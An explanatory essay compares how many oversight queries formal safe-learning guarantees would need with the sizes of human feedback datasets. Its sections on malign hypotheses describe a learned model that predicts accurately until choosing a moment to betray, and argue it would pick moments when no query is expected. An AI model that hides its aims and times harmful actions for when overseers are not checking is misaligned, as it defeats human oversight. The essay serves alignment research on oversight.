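# How many questions could a deployed AI system ask its human overseers? Human feedback datasets as a measure

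## What is an oversight query, and why compare it with training data?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can check what the system is about to do and can correct or stop it. One way to arrange this is for the system to make oversight queries, each of which is a request for a human to decide or judge something before the system continues. For example, a coding agent might stop to ask whether it may delete a folder, or a program that reads medical scans might pass an unclear scan to a radiologist and wait for the verdict.

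Every query takes up somebody's time. The query budget is the number of oversight queries that people can answer, either as a total or as a share of the system's actions. A total of 10,000 queries takes the same amount of work whether the system runs for a week or for ten years, but a budget set as a share grows with use. If a system takes a million actions a day, a budget of one action in a hundred means 10,000 queries every day.

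Asking for help makes most sense when a mistake can't be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm, because most algorithms learn by trying every behaviour and keeping what works. That would be an unacceptable way for a surgical robot to learn. They propose that the system ask a designated supervisor for help, such as a doctor who oversees AI doctors or a driver who can take over a robotic car. They also want the rate of asking to fall towards zero as the system gains experience. Whether it is practical to answer the questions asked before then depends on how many there are.

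### How an asking learner works

An asking learner is a learning system that acts when its plausible hypotheses agree and asks a human when they disagree. Here, a hypothesis is a complete rule for predicting what the human would do.

Suppose a small firm has a program that is meant to handle its invoices as the owner would. The program starts with three hypotheses about the owner, and then three invoices arrive.

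| Invoice | Hypothesis 1: the owner pays if it matches an order | Hypothesis 2: the owner pays if the supplier is known | Hypothesis 3: the owner pays if it is under $500 | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200, known supplier, matches an order | pay | pay | pay | pays |
| $5,000, unknown sender, no order | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuses |
| $300, known supplier, no order | refuse | pay | pay | asks the owner |

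The owner refuses the third invoice. Hypotheses 2 and 3 had predicted payment, so the program drops both. Only one hypothesis remains, so the program needs no further queries. The three decisions required only one oversight query, because the first two could be made without determining which hypothesis was right.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out this procedure in general form. The learner must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know" and then see the right answer. It says "I don't know" only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, so each answer it sees rules out at least one of them. With three hypotheses, it therefore needs at most two questions. In one of the paper's examples, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons there are 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner needs at most 89 questions to predict every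 evening correctly. A learner that only memorised what happened with each group of patrons might have to ask about all 1,024 possible groups.

The procedure can fail if the owner follows some fourth rule. The three hypotheses can then all agree and all be wrong, and the program will act without asking. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, presents the same kind of learner and counts this among its main problems. The true rule has to be among the learner's hypotheses, but a complete model of the real world is too large to fit inside a computer. Imitating one person is less demanding than modelling the whole world, but the person's true rule still has to be among the hypotheses.

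### Prior weight and malign hypotheses

A more realistic learner considers far more than three hypotheses and cannot give them all equal weight. It assigns each one a prior weight, which is its share of belief before the learner has seen any data. The weights add up to one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a standard choice in which each hypothesis is a computer program and every extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. When a human answers a query, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the answer, then rescales the weights so they again add up to one.

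Cohen and colleagues rank the hypotheses by current weight and call one plausible if its weight is at least a set fraction of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. A smaller fraction admits more hypotheses, which makes the learner safer but also makes disagreement, and so questions, more common.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the hypotheses usually give probabilities instead of definite predictions. Suppose three plausible hypotheses put the chance that the owner pays a certain invoice at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the chance that the owner refuses at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the hypotheses gives it. It therefore pays with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.1, and asks the owner with the remaining probability of 0.4. The more closely the hypotheses agree, the less often the learner asks.

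Cohen and colleagues tested their learner on an invented travel agency, where an employee chooses restaurants for three clients who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The learner has about half a million hypotheses about how the employee chooses. Over 32,768 time steps it made about 487 queries on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. That number of queries is equal to 1.5% of all steps, but about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps on which a client wanted a recommendation. A query budget stated as a percentage therefore needs to specify what counts as an action.

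The proposal is concerned with a worse danger than fussy clients. A malign hypothesis predicts well until a moment it chooses, then predicts wrongly to cause harm. A hypothesis can choose if it is a program that plans and pursues goals, and a learner that considers every program up to some length will consider some programs like that. Such a program could gain influence by predicting accurately for as long as that served its goals. Cohen and colleagues announced their paper in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and the discussion under it includes an extreme example, in which a program simulates an alien civilisation whose members work out that somebody is using their predictions and wait for a good moment to betray them. How much prior weight such programs would get is disputed.

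The invoice program shows why a hypothesis can't be trusted just because it has been accurate so far. Suppose a fourth, malign hypothesis matches Hypothesis 1, the true one, on every ordinary invoice. The two differ only when a stranger demands the firm's entire bank balance without any order behind it, which the malign hypothesis predicts the owner would pay. Until that happens, both give the same probability to every answer, so each update multiplies their weights by the same number. If the malign hypothesis started with twice the weight of the true one, it still has twice the weight after a thousand invoices, and a program that always follows its top-ranked hypothesis would send the stranger the money.

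The asking learner does not send the payment. One plausible hypothesis predicts that the owner will refuse and another predicts payment, so the learner asks. The owner refuses, which rules out the malign hypothesis. As the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* explains, a single query can stop the betrayal even when the malign hypothesis has many times the weight of the true one. This works only if the true hypothesis stays plausible and the human answers correctly.

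In effect, any one plausible hypothesis can stop the system from acting without permission. This blocks the betrayal, but it also means that malign hypotheses can each force a question at a different moment, so the formal guarantees have to allow for a great many questions.

Today's neural networks do not keep a list of weighted hypotheses. One participant in the same discussion expects efficient algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, and another thinks most of the danger comes from the ways ordinary training departs from the weighted-hypothesis model. A rough substitute is to train several networks on the same data and see where they disagree. Researchers have done this, including in one prominent case from the history of training on human feedback.

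### How AI systems learn from human judgements

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs from human opinion alone. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that score well, needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would have cost far too much. Instead, they showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of the system's behaviour and asked which was better. They then trained a second network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and the experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

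Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors and sent the person the pairs on which their predictions differed most. Disagreement could also trigger an oversight query, but these questions served to improve the predictor, and the robot kept moving while the person decided. The selection rule was also crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs without it.

Language models came to need the same treatment. After its first stage of training, a model has learned only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large model of this kind the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about governors, senators and the rules of the calendar. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers hire labelers, people paid to judge what a model should write. *Training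 language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. After a screening test, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

The labelers supplied two kinds of material, demonstrations and preference labels. A demonstration is an answer that a human writes for a model to imitate. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who wants help replying to a professor about a late assignment. A good demonstration is a short, polite reply that apologises and names a new date. A preference label is a human's judgement of which of two model outputs is better. In the same example, the labeler might compare that polite reply with one advising the student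 to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it, and would mark the polite one as better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, which is a large part of why developers collect preference labels. A labeler can also produce several preference labels at once by ranking more than two answers. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

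The preference labels go into a reward model, which is a model trained to predict them. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. The usual formula turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the probability that a labeler prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices labelers made. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from what it learned from the demonstrations. For InstructGPT, this last step used prompts without human labels, and the reward model, rather than the labelers, scored every answer the training run produced.

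Human feedback dominated this phase of training when ChatGPT appeared, but it no longer does. Lambert describes it as one component among others, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

### What the comparison measures

Answering oversight queries and labelling training data both require human judgements about model behaviour. A person looks at a situation and at what a model did or might do, then gives a verdict or shows what should happen instead. When Cohen and colleagues' learner queries a human, the human picks the action, which is very close to writing a demonstration. When a system presents two plans for a human to choose between, the reply has the form of a preference label.

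Developers have long bought human judgements in bulk to train AI systems, but there is no long commercial record of oversight queries of the kind an asking learner would make. The training datasets that developers describe range over several orders of magnitude in size, and they show how many judgements some developers have been able to afford. Researchers already take the price of these labels into account. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compare human and machine-made preference data by what the same sum of money buys, and Liu and colleagues describe choosing comparisons as a problem of spending a limited annotation budget well.

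One can compare the number of queries a safety guarantee requires with the number of human judgements, of any kind, that developers have paid for. If they have already bought that many several times over, the volume at least has a precedent. If the guarantee requires a billion times more than everything they have bought, the proposal needs a guarantee that requires fewer queries or a far cheaper source of answers.

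Human feedback datasets indicate the scale of questioning that developers have paid for, but they don't establish an upper limit. A developer that bought a dataset could afford at least that many labels, and might have been able to afford ten times more. It may have stopped buying because further labels no longer improved the model. Training also differs from oversight in other ways. For example, nothing sits idle while a labeler thinks, whereas a deployed system may have to wait for its overseer's answer. If the work were valuable or dangerous enough, someone might pay for more answers than any developer has bought so far.

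## How many queries do the formal guarantees ask for?

Cohen and colleagues' asking learner made about 487 queries in the travel-agency experiment, but the upper bound in its formal guarantee is far higher. The bound is so large because of how the learner treats unlikely hypotheses.

### The algorithm and its bound

In Cohen and colleagues' method, a fraction α determines which hypotheses are plausible enough to include in the "top set". The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to it, and asks the human with the remaining probability. Only the human's choices change the hypotheses' weights, so steps on which the learner acts alone provide no evidence.

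Suppose three hypotheses have current weights of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. If α is 0.01, the third hypothesis falls outside the top set, and the learner ignores it even if it is true. If α is 0.00001, the third hypothesis stays in the set, and the learner queries when its predictions differ from those of the others. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the true hypothesis ever dropping out is at most α/w, where w is its prior weight. To keep that chance small, the designer has to set α well below w.

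Their Theorem 1 limits the querying. If θ is the probability that the learner asks at a given step and |A| is the number of available actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The theorem bounds the sum of the cubed query probabilities, so queries must become rarer, but their total number can still grow without limit. For example, if the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would never add up to more than about 2.6, but the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first hundred million.

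Since α has to shrink with w, the bound effectively grows with the fourth power of 1/w. If the prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, making the true hypothesis ten bits longer raises the bound about a trillionfold. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a weakness. The only proof they found is roundabout, and they don't know whether a better bound is possible.

### The bound applied to the travel agency

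The travel-agency learner has 17 actions, namely the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no restaurant features and the option of doing nothing. Each hypothesis gives one of three probabilities to each of the four features for each of the three clients, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses. The weights that Cohen and colleagues report from partway through a run fit a prior that treats all of these equally, so w is 1/531,441. They set α to 10⁻¹⁴. The bound is then

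17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰

Each cubed probability is at most one, so even a learner that asked at all 32,768 steps would reach a sum of only 32,768. The theorem therefore puts no limit on the number of queries in any run shorter than about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

Some of the gap between this figure and 487 comes from the very small α, which keeps the chance of losing the true hypothesis below about five in a billion. If the designer accepted a 1% chance, α could be about 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 3 × 10³¹.

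The rest of the gap arises because the theorem covers every possible set of hypotheses, and the travel agency's set is an easy one. A hypothesis that is wrong about a client's tastes gives wrong probabilities whenever that client wants a meal, so evidence against it builds up quickly. The learner was also far more cautious than it needed to be. After 1,000 steps of one run, the best-supported hypothesis gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22 for one client. A rival hypothesis with about a four-millionth of the weight gave 0.11, and the learner used 0.11 because α was so small.

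No hypothesis in this experiment is malign. Each keeps the same probabilities forever, so none can predict well for a thousand steps and then switch to predictions that harm the learner. The 487 queries are good evidence that the theorem greatly overstates how many queries it takes to learn ordinary preferences, but they provide no evidence about how many it takes when some hypotheses are malign.

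### A case that forces N queries

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, described such a case in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A learner has N hypotheses about a human, of which only one is true, and faces N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. In one decision, the catastrophic action is right under every false hypothesis. In each of the others, the safe action is wrong under a single false hypothesis and right under all the rest, including the true one.

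On every decision, then, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The learner can't tell whether that hypothesis is false or the only true one, so it has to ask. If it is false, the answer rules out only that one. If the dangerous decision comes near the end, the learner will have asked almost N questions.

With equal weights, the true hypothesis has a prior weight w of 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. Cohen agreed that no proof could improve on this in the worst case. Christiano thought w for a realistic model of a human was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, in which case 1/w would have about 30 trillion digits.

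*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves a related lower bound for learning from an expert whose answers are noisy. Any algorithm that keeps its mistakes low must sometimes make a number of queries that grows with the star number, which is roughly the largest number of situations that can each have their own rival hypothesis, one that contradicts the truth in that situation and almost nowhere else. In one example with T steps and √T hypotheses, an algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries can make at least √T more mistakes than the best predictor. For a million steps, √T is 1,000.

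Sekhari and colleagues' results suggest that a learner needs many queries when many hypotheses can each differ from the truth at a separate moment, as malign hypotheses could. A large number of hypotheses does not by itself make many queries necessary. There are infinitely many linear functions with d adjustable numbers, but the measure of difficulty in their upper bound grows only in proportion to d.

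### Kosoy's algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, replied to Christiano with a sketch of an algorithm that needs few queries if malign hypotheses have little prior weight. The sketch assumes that there are two possible actions and that the human and all the hypotheses are deterministic. The designer also has to know two numbers in advance:

- δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis.
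- ε is an upper limit on the total prior weight of all the malign hypotheses.

The learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up, for each action, the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict it. It acts if one action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if all the survivors agree. Otherwise it asks the human and drops every hypothesis that predicted the wrong action.

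Malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, so they cannot produce a lead of more than ε. Whenever the learner acts on a larger lead, it would have chosen the same action using only the harmless hypotheses. Kosoy assumes that following the harmless hypotheses is safe. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' learner, this learner can act even when a plausible hypothesis supports a different action.

At the start, the surviving hypotheses have a total weight far greater than ε. If the learner has to ask, the two sides must be almost equal, so the answer removes about half the weight. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is down to about ε. Each later query removes at least one hypothesis, which has a weight of at least δ, so there can be only about ε/δ more. The total is therefore roughly

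log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

The weight ratio ε/δ compares the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses with that of the true one. If the malign hypotheses have a total weight of one in a thousand and the true hypothesis has a weight of one in a million, the learner needs about 10 queries to halve the weight down to one in a thousand, and then at most about 1,000 more.

| Malign weight, ε | True weight, δ | Weight ratio, ε/δ | Halving queries | Later queries, at most |
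|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | about 20 | about 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 million | about 10 | about 1 million |

This is consistent with Christiano's case, where the false hypotheses have almost all the weight. In that case, ε is close to one and δ is 1/N, so the count is again about N.

If the true hypothesis is as improbable as Christiano thinks, the learner would also need many halving queries. With w at 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ and a weight ratio of 1,000, it would need about a hundred trillion, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the weight. Longer answers rule out more. Cohen and colleagues also suggest pre-training the learner on a long run of human decisions before it acts alone, which would do much of the halving in advance. But pre-training can't remove a malign hypothesis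 that predicts all of those decisions correctly, so the learner would still need the later queries.

Christiano accepted that Kosoy's sketch settles the number of queries for a deterministic human. For a human who is not perfectly consistent, he expected the number to grow with the square of the weight ratio, since a malign hypothesis could do harm through many small shifts in probability. A ratio of 1,000 would then mean around a million queries. He was also concerned that running all the malign hypotheses as well as the main one could multiply the computation needed for each decision by the weight ratio.

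The algorithm's safety depends on the value chosen for ε. If the malign hypotheses have more weight than the designer thought, they can produce a lead large enough to make the learner act. Kosoy acknowledged that finding good values for ε and δ would not be easy.

### How large is the weight ratio?

Christiano saw a significant chance that the weight ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more, which would require far more queries than people could ever answer. He believed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, held the same view. Christiano argued that if a model of a human takes a trillion bits to write down, it would not be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than an effective malign one, a difference of one ten-billionth of the total length. Under a prior that halves a program's weight for every extra bit, the malign program would then have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the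 intended one.

Cohen's best guess was that the malign program would be longer than an honest one. It has to work out what the human would do, or it would lose its influence, and it also has to decide when to betray the learner. Removing the part that plans the betrayal would leave an honest model, which should be simpler.

Christiano answered that a part of a program can take more bits to write down than the whole. A short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. A malign program might contain a short general method for reasoning about the world, use it to derive a detailed model of the human, and so be shorter than any direct description of that human. Cohen could reply that an honest program could use the same method. Christiano thought this was the hard part of the problem, and that if the reply worked, one could use the shortest program without further protection.

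Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when malign hypotheses would betray. Cohen thought the N-hypothesis case "preposterous" as a description of the real world. He argued that some moments offer much more influence than others, so many malign hypotheses would choose the same ones, and a single answer would then remove all of them. Betraying at different moments would use up the overseers' time, but a hypothesis that betrayed early to help do this would gain nothing for itself. Christiano replied that a moment many hypotheses choose is a bad one, because the learner is almost certain to ask then. A competent malign hypothesis would prefer a less valuable moment when it expected no query.

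Kosoy offered a different reason for expecting a small ratio. She argued that if the laws of physics were much easier to describe as part of a malign simulation, we would probably be living in one and would have worse problems than AI. She later withdrew this argument because a hypothesis has to specify both the laws of physics and which part of the world the learner's observations come from. A malign hypothesis can specify that part with a short description, because an attacker would target exactly the kind of learner whose decisions matter. She proposed a prior that would remove this advantage by making such descriptions short for every hypothesis. Christiano doubted that anyone could design a prior without leaving some other gap for an attacker to exploit.

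The number of queries depends heavily on this disagreement. If the malign hypotheses have an advantage of ten bits, the ratio is about 1,000. At 20 bits it is about a million, and at 100 bits the method is unusable. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the lengths of these programs or the difference between them. Cohen's argument makes a small ratio plausible, but Christiano's example of a short program that generates a longer one shows that we can't assume it.

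### Guarantees based on similarity

Plaut and colleagues avoided prior weights in their 2024 paper, partly because updating the weight of every hypothesis is impractical in a complex environment. Their learner compares each new situation with those it has already asked about. It asks for help if no similar enough situation supports the action it is considering, and it also makes some queries at random.

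The paper first proves that, in general, a learner can't reliably avoid catastrophe if it asks for help on only a vanishing share of steps. For example, situations could be points on a line divided into many short sections, where an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. A learner that asks so rarely has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long run these risks add up to near-certain catastrophe, even if the human supervisor would have avoided it.

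The guarantee becomes possible if the supervisor's way of deciding belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a query then fall towards zero as runs get longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that must also perform a task well in a world where some mistakes are permanent. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the number of queries in a run of T steps grows no faster than T to the power of (2n+1)/(2n+2). The table applies this bound, ignoring constant factors.

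| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a query in a run of a million steps | Length of run at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

The share falls so slowly because the learner has to cover the whole space of situations with answers. If ten evenly spaced answers cover a line, covering a ten-dimensional space at the same spacing takes ten billion. According to the 2025 paper, existing examples could remove the need to cover the whole space with queries.

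These results need no estimate of the weight ratio, but they rest on other strong assumptions. The learner has to observe the situation fully and measure perfectly how similar it is to earlier ones. An action that was safe in one situation also has to be almost as safe in any similar one. Plaut and colleagues compare the perfect measurement to a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built, and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

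### Handing over control, or doing nothing

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) again uses weighted hypotheses, but it averages over all of them instead of letting each plausible one force a query. It tries to maximise a reward. The true reward always lies between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a very large loss. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it expects little gain from an unfamiliar plan and some chance of that loss, so it avoids the plan. If its expected reward falls too low, it hands control to a human or another trusted mentor.

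The agent also hands over at random so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The probability of a random handover at step t is t to the power of −1/3, which is one in a hundred at the millionth step. The number of handovers greatly understates the mentor's work, because each handover lasts for many steps, and longer if the agent plans further ahead. At the millionth step, an agent that looks about ten steps ahead would hand over for about 23 steps at a time, and the mentor would be in control about a fifth of the time. For an agent that looks about a hundred steps ahead, those figures would be about 230 steps and about 70% of the time.

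The agent's performance guarantee depends only on the logarithm of 1/w, where w is now the prior weight of the true environment. This is much better than the fourth power, but the safety guarantee is also different. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, when acting for itself, will not be the first to cause any event that a short program could recognise. The proof does not cover harms that only a long program could recognise. It also assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, and the result keeps people safe only if the mentors are safe.

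Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, do without a mentor because supervising every deployed system may be impractical. Their agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and at each step it either follows that policy or does nothing. It experiments only where a mistake can't be too harmful, and this makes its average loss per step shrink towards zero if the situations keep coming from the same source. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very unfamiliar, in which case the safe choice is never to act. The agent makes no oversight queries, but it learns nothing while it waits, and the method only works where doing nothing is safe, which rules out tasks like steering a car on a motorway.

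## How many human judgements have language models been trained on?

The formal guarantees could require about a thousand human answers or far more than people could ever give, depending on the method and the weight ratio. Most published totals for training datasets lie between ten thousand and a little over a million. These totals are easy to misread, because researchers count in different units and several popular datasets contain no judgements that a developer asked anyone to make.

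### The published totals

The early experiments were small. Christiano and colleagues asked for 700 human comparisons between pairs of clips for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, or about 44,000 in total. They also answered 900 queries themselves to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Contractors made most of the other comparisons, but the paper doesn't state how many contractors there were.

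Three years later, OpenAI used the same approach to train a language model to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries, which took labelers thousands of hours. The researchers recruited labelers through Upwork and two labeling companies. They don't say how many people took part, though 21 labelers answered a voluntary survey.

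For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained models on 12,725 prompts with demonstrations and 33,207 prompts with ranked answers. They set aside another 19,540 such prompts to check the models during development.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a larger set of preference labels that Anthropic collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and chose one before continuing. They picked the more helpful reply in conversations where they asked for help, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke the model. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Most of the data came through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of it.

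The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had labelers check a model's solutions to mathematics problems (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). The labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the labels only up to the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers preferred solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their best reward model rated highly, because labels on these would correct the reward model's mistakes.

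*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) relied on volunteers. More than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 tasks, in which they wrote prompts and replies, rated messages and ranked answers. The dataset has 152,867 messages that people submitted and 461,292 quality ratings. The project used points and leaderboards to keep volunteers interested, and a few volunteers contributed a large share of the data.

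*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the chat models of that name, reports a much higher figure for paid work. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, as well as 27,540 demonstrations. For each comparison, a labeler wrote a prompt, chose between two replies and recorded how much better the chosen reply was.

| Year | Dataset | Kind of judgement | Count | Labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Robotics tasks and Atari games | choice between two short clips | about 44,000 | unknown |
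| 2020 | OpenAI's Reddit summaries | choice between two summaries | 64,832 | unknown; 21 answered a survey |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, training data only | demonstration | 12,725 | about 40 for both kinds |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, training data only | ranking of four to nine answers | 33,207 | about 40 for both kinds |
| 2022 | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | choice between two replies | about 162,000 | about 20 supplied 80% |
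| 2023 | PRM800K | verdict on one step of a solution | about 800,000 | unknown |
| 2023 | OpenAssistant | writing, rating and ranking tasks | over 625,000 | over 13,500 volunteers |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | choice between two replies | 1,418,091 | unknown |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | demonstration | 27,540 | unknown |

If the 20 busiest workers supplied 80% of Anthropic's full set, they made about 6,500 comparisons each, whereas the OpenAssistant volunteers averaged about 46 tasks each. A few dozen committed people could therefore answer around a hundred thousand questions of this kind, although the answers would reflect only their judgement.

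Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after a few tens of thousands because it found that these were enough and that its model's own answers were often as good as the ones labelers had written. It also got better results when it set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources and used a much smaller set of its own. But its reward models were still improving as more preference labels came in, so comparisons beyond the 1.4 million it collected would still have had some value.

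### What counts as one judgement

In a training dataset, the closest equivalent to an oversight query is one instance of a person considering a case and giving an answer. Published totals often count smaller units.

Rankings show how large the difference can be. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many answers each prompt had. The upper figure is nearly as large as Meta's total. But the labelers made far fewer than 1.2 million separate decisions, because someone who puts nine answers in order has to settle only the eight neighbouring pairs, and the other 28 follow from the order.

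Because the pairs overlapped, the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together and treated each one as a separate example. After a single pass through the data, it fitted those examples too closely and did worse on new ones. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together. Each ranking should likewise count once in a comparison with oversight queries.

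The total excludes other questions the same labelers answered. They could give an output a quality score from one to seven and answer up to 11 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. If every question was in use, labelers ranking four answers would also have given 48 of these responses. Counting them would increase the total without any change in the work the labelers did.

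PRM800K has 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions, or nearly 11 per solution. The labeler reads the problem once and has already followed the first seven steps on reaching the eighth. If an agent asked about eight steps on eight separate occasions, its overseer might have to reconstruct the situation each time. For that kind of oversight, the number of solutions is a better guide than the number of labels. The number of labels would be a fairer measure if one person watched the agent throughout and approved each step in turn.

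Anthropic's conversations look similar, with about four comparisons in each, or roughly 40,000 conversations. Here it makes sense to count every comparison, because the worker's choice determined how the conversation continued, and the next pair of replies did not exist until the worker had chosen a reply and written another message. This is quite close to an agent that stops several times during a task to ask a question.

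Growing datasets can also lead to double counting. OpenAI trained four generations of its summary reward model, each on all the labels available at the time, which numbered roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000. Adding the four training sets would give about 165,000 labels, but the labelers had made only about 65,000 judgements.

Later papers sometimes give different sizes for the same data. Meta lists 176,625 comparisons from OpenAI's summary project, almost three times the original figure. OpenAI also released judgements it had collected to evaluate its models, which may explain part of the gap. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) puts Anthropic's dataset at 86,000 comparisons, which matches the first of Anthropic's three batches.

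A published total can also undercount the judgements people made. Anthropic kept a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference, so its workers made more than 162,000 choices. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that people could not compare. An overseer who replies "I can't tell" has still spent time on the query, so a query budget has to include answers that a training dataset would drop.

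| Dataset | Count in the smallest units | Count of separate occasions |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT rankings | 199,000 to 1.2 million pairs | 33,207 rankings |
| PRM800K | about 800,000 step labels | about 75,000 solutions |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | about 162,000 comparisons | about 162,000 comparisons |

InstructGPT's demonstrations have a similar problem that is harder to correct. Early in the project, labelers wrote general instructions, each with several examples. OpenAI then made several training items from a single instruction by choosing different sets of examples. The 12,725 demonstration prompts therefore came from a smaller number of writing tasks.

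### Votes and machine-made labels

Some of the largest preference datasets consist of unpaid human judgements. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,563 items from Reddit and uses readers' votes to infer which of two comments on the same post people preferred. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) calls the dataset "human-annotated", which is fair in that people cast the votes. But those readers were voting for their own reasons, on comments that other people had written. No developer had to find, instruct or pay them, so the dataset doesn't show how many answers a developer could buy.

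Developers often use this kind of data alongside paid labels. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and use such data, Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons from Reddit, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Meta combined its own labels with public datasets, for a total of about 2.9 million comparisons. Some 1.1 million of these came from StackExchange and the Stanford dataset, and another 33,000 were synthetic. Meta's own labelers supplied a little under half of the total, so 2.9 million is roughly twice the number of judgements Meta bought.

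*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors talk to two language models at once and vote for the one they prefer. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, covering over 50 models. These votes are the kind of human judgement that a reward model learns from, and they outnumber Anthropic's. However, each visitor cast fewer than three votes on average and chose what to ask. A deployed system would need people to answer its own questions, at times it could not choose, and there is little reason to expect strangers to do this unpaid.

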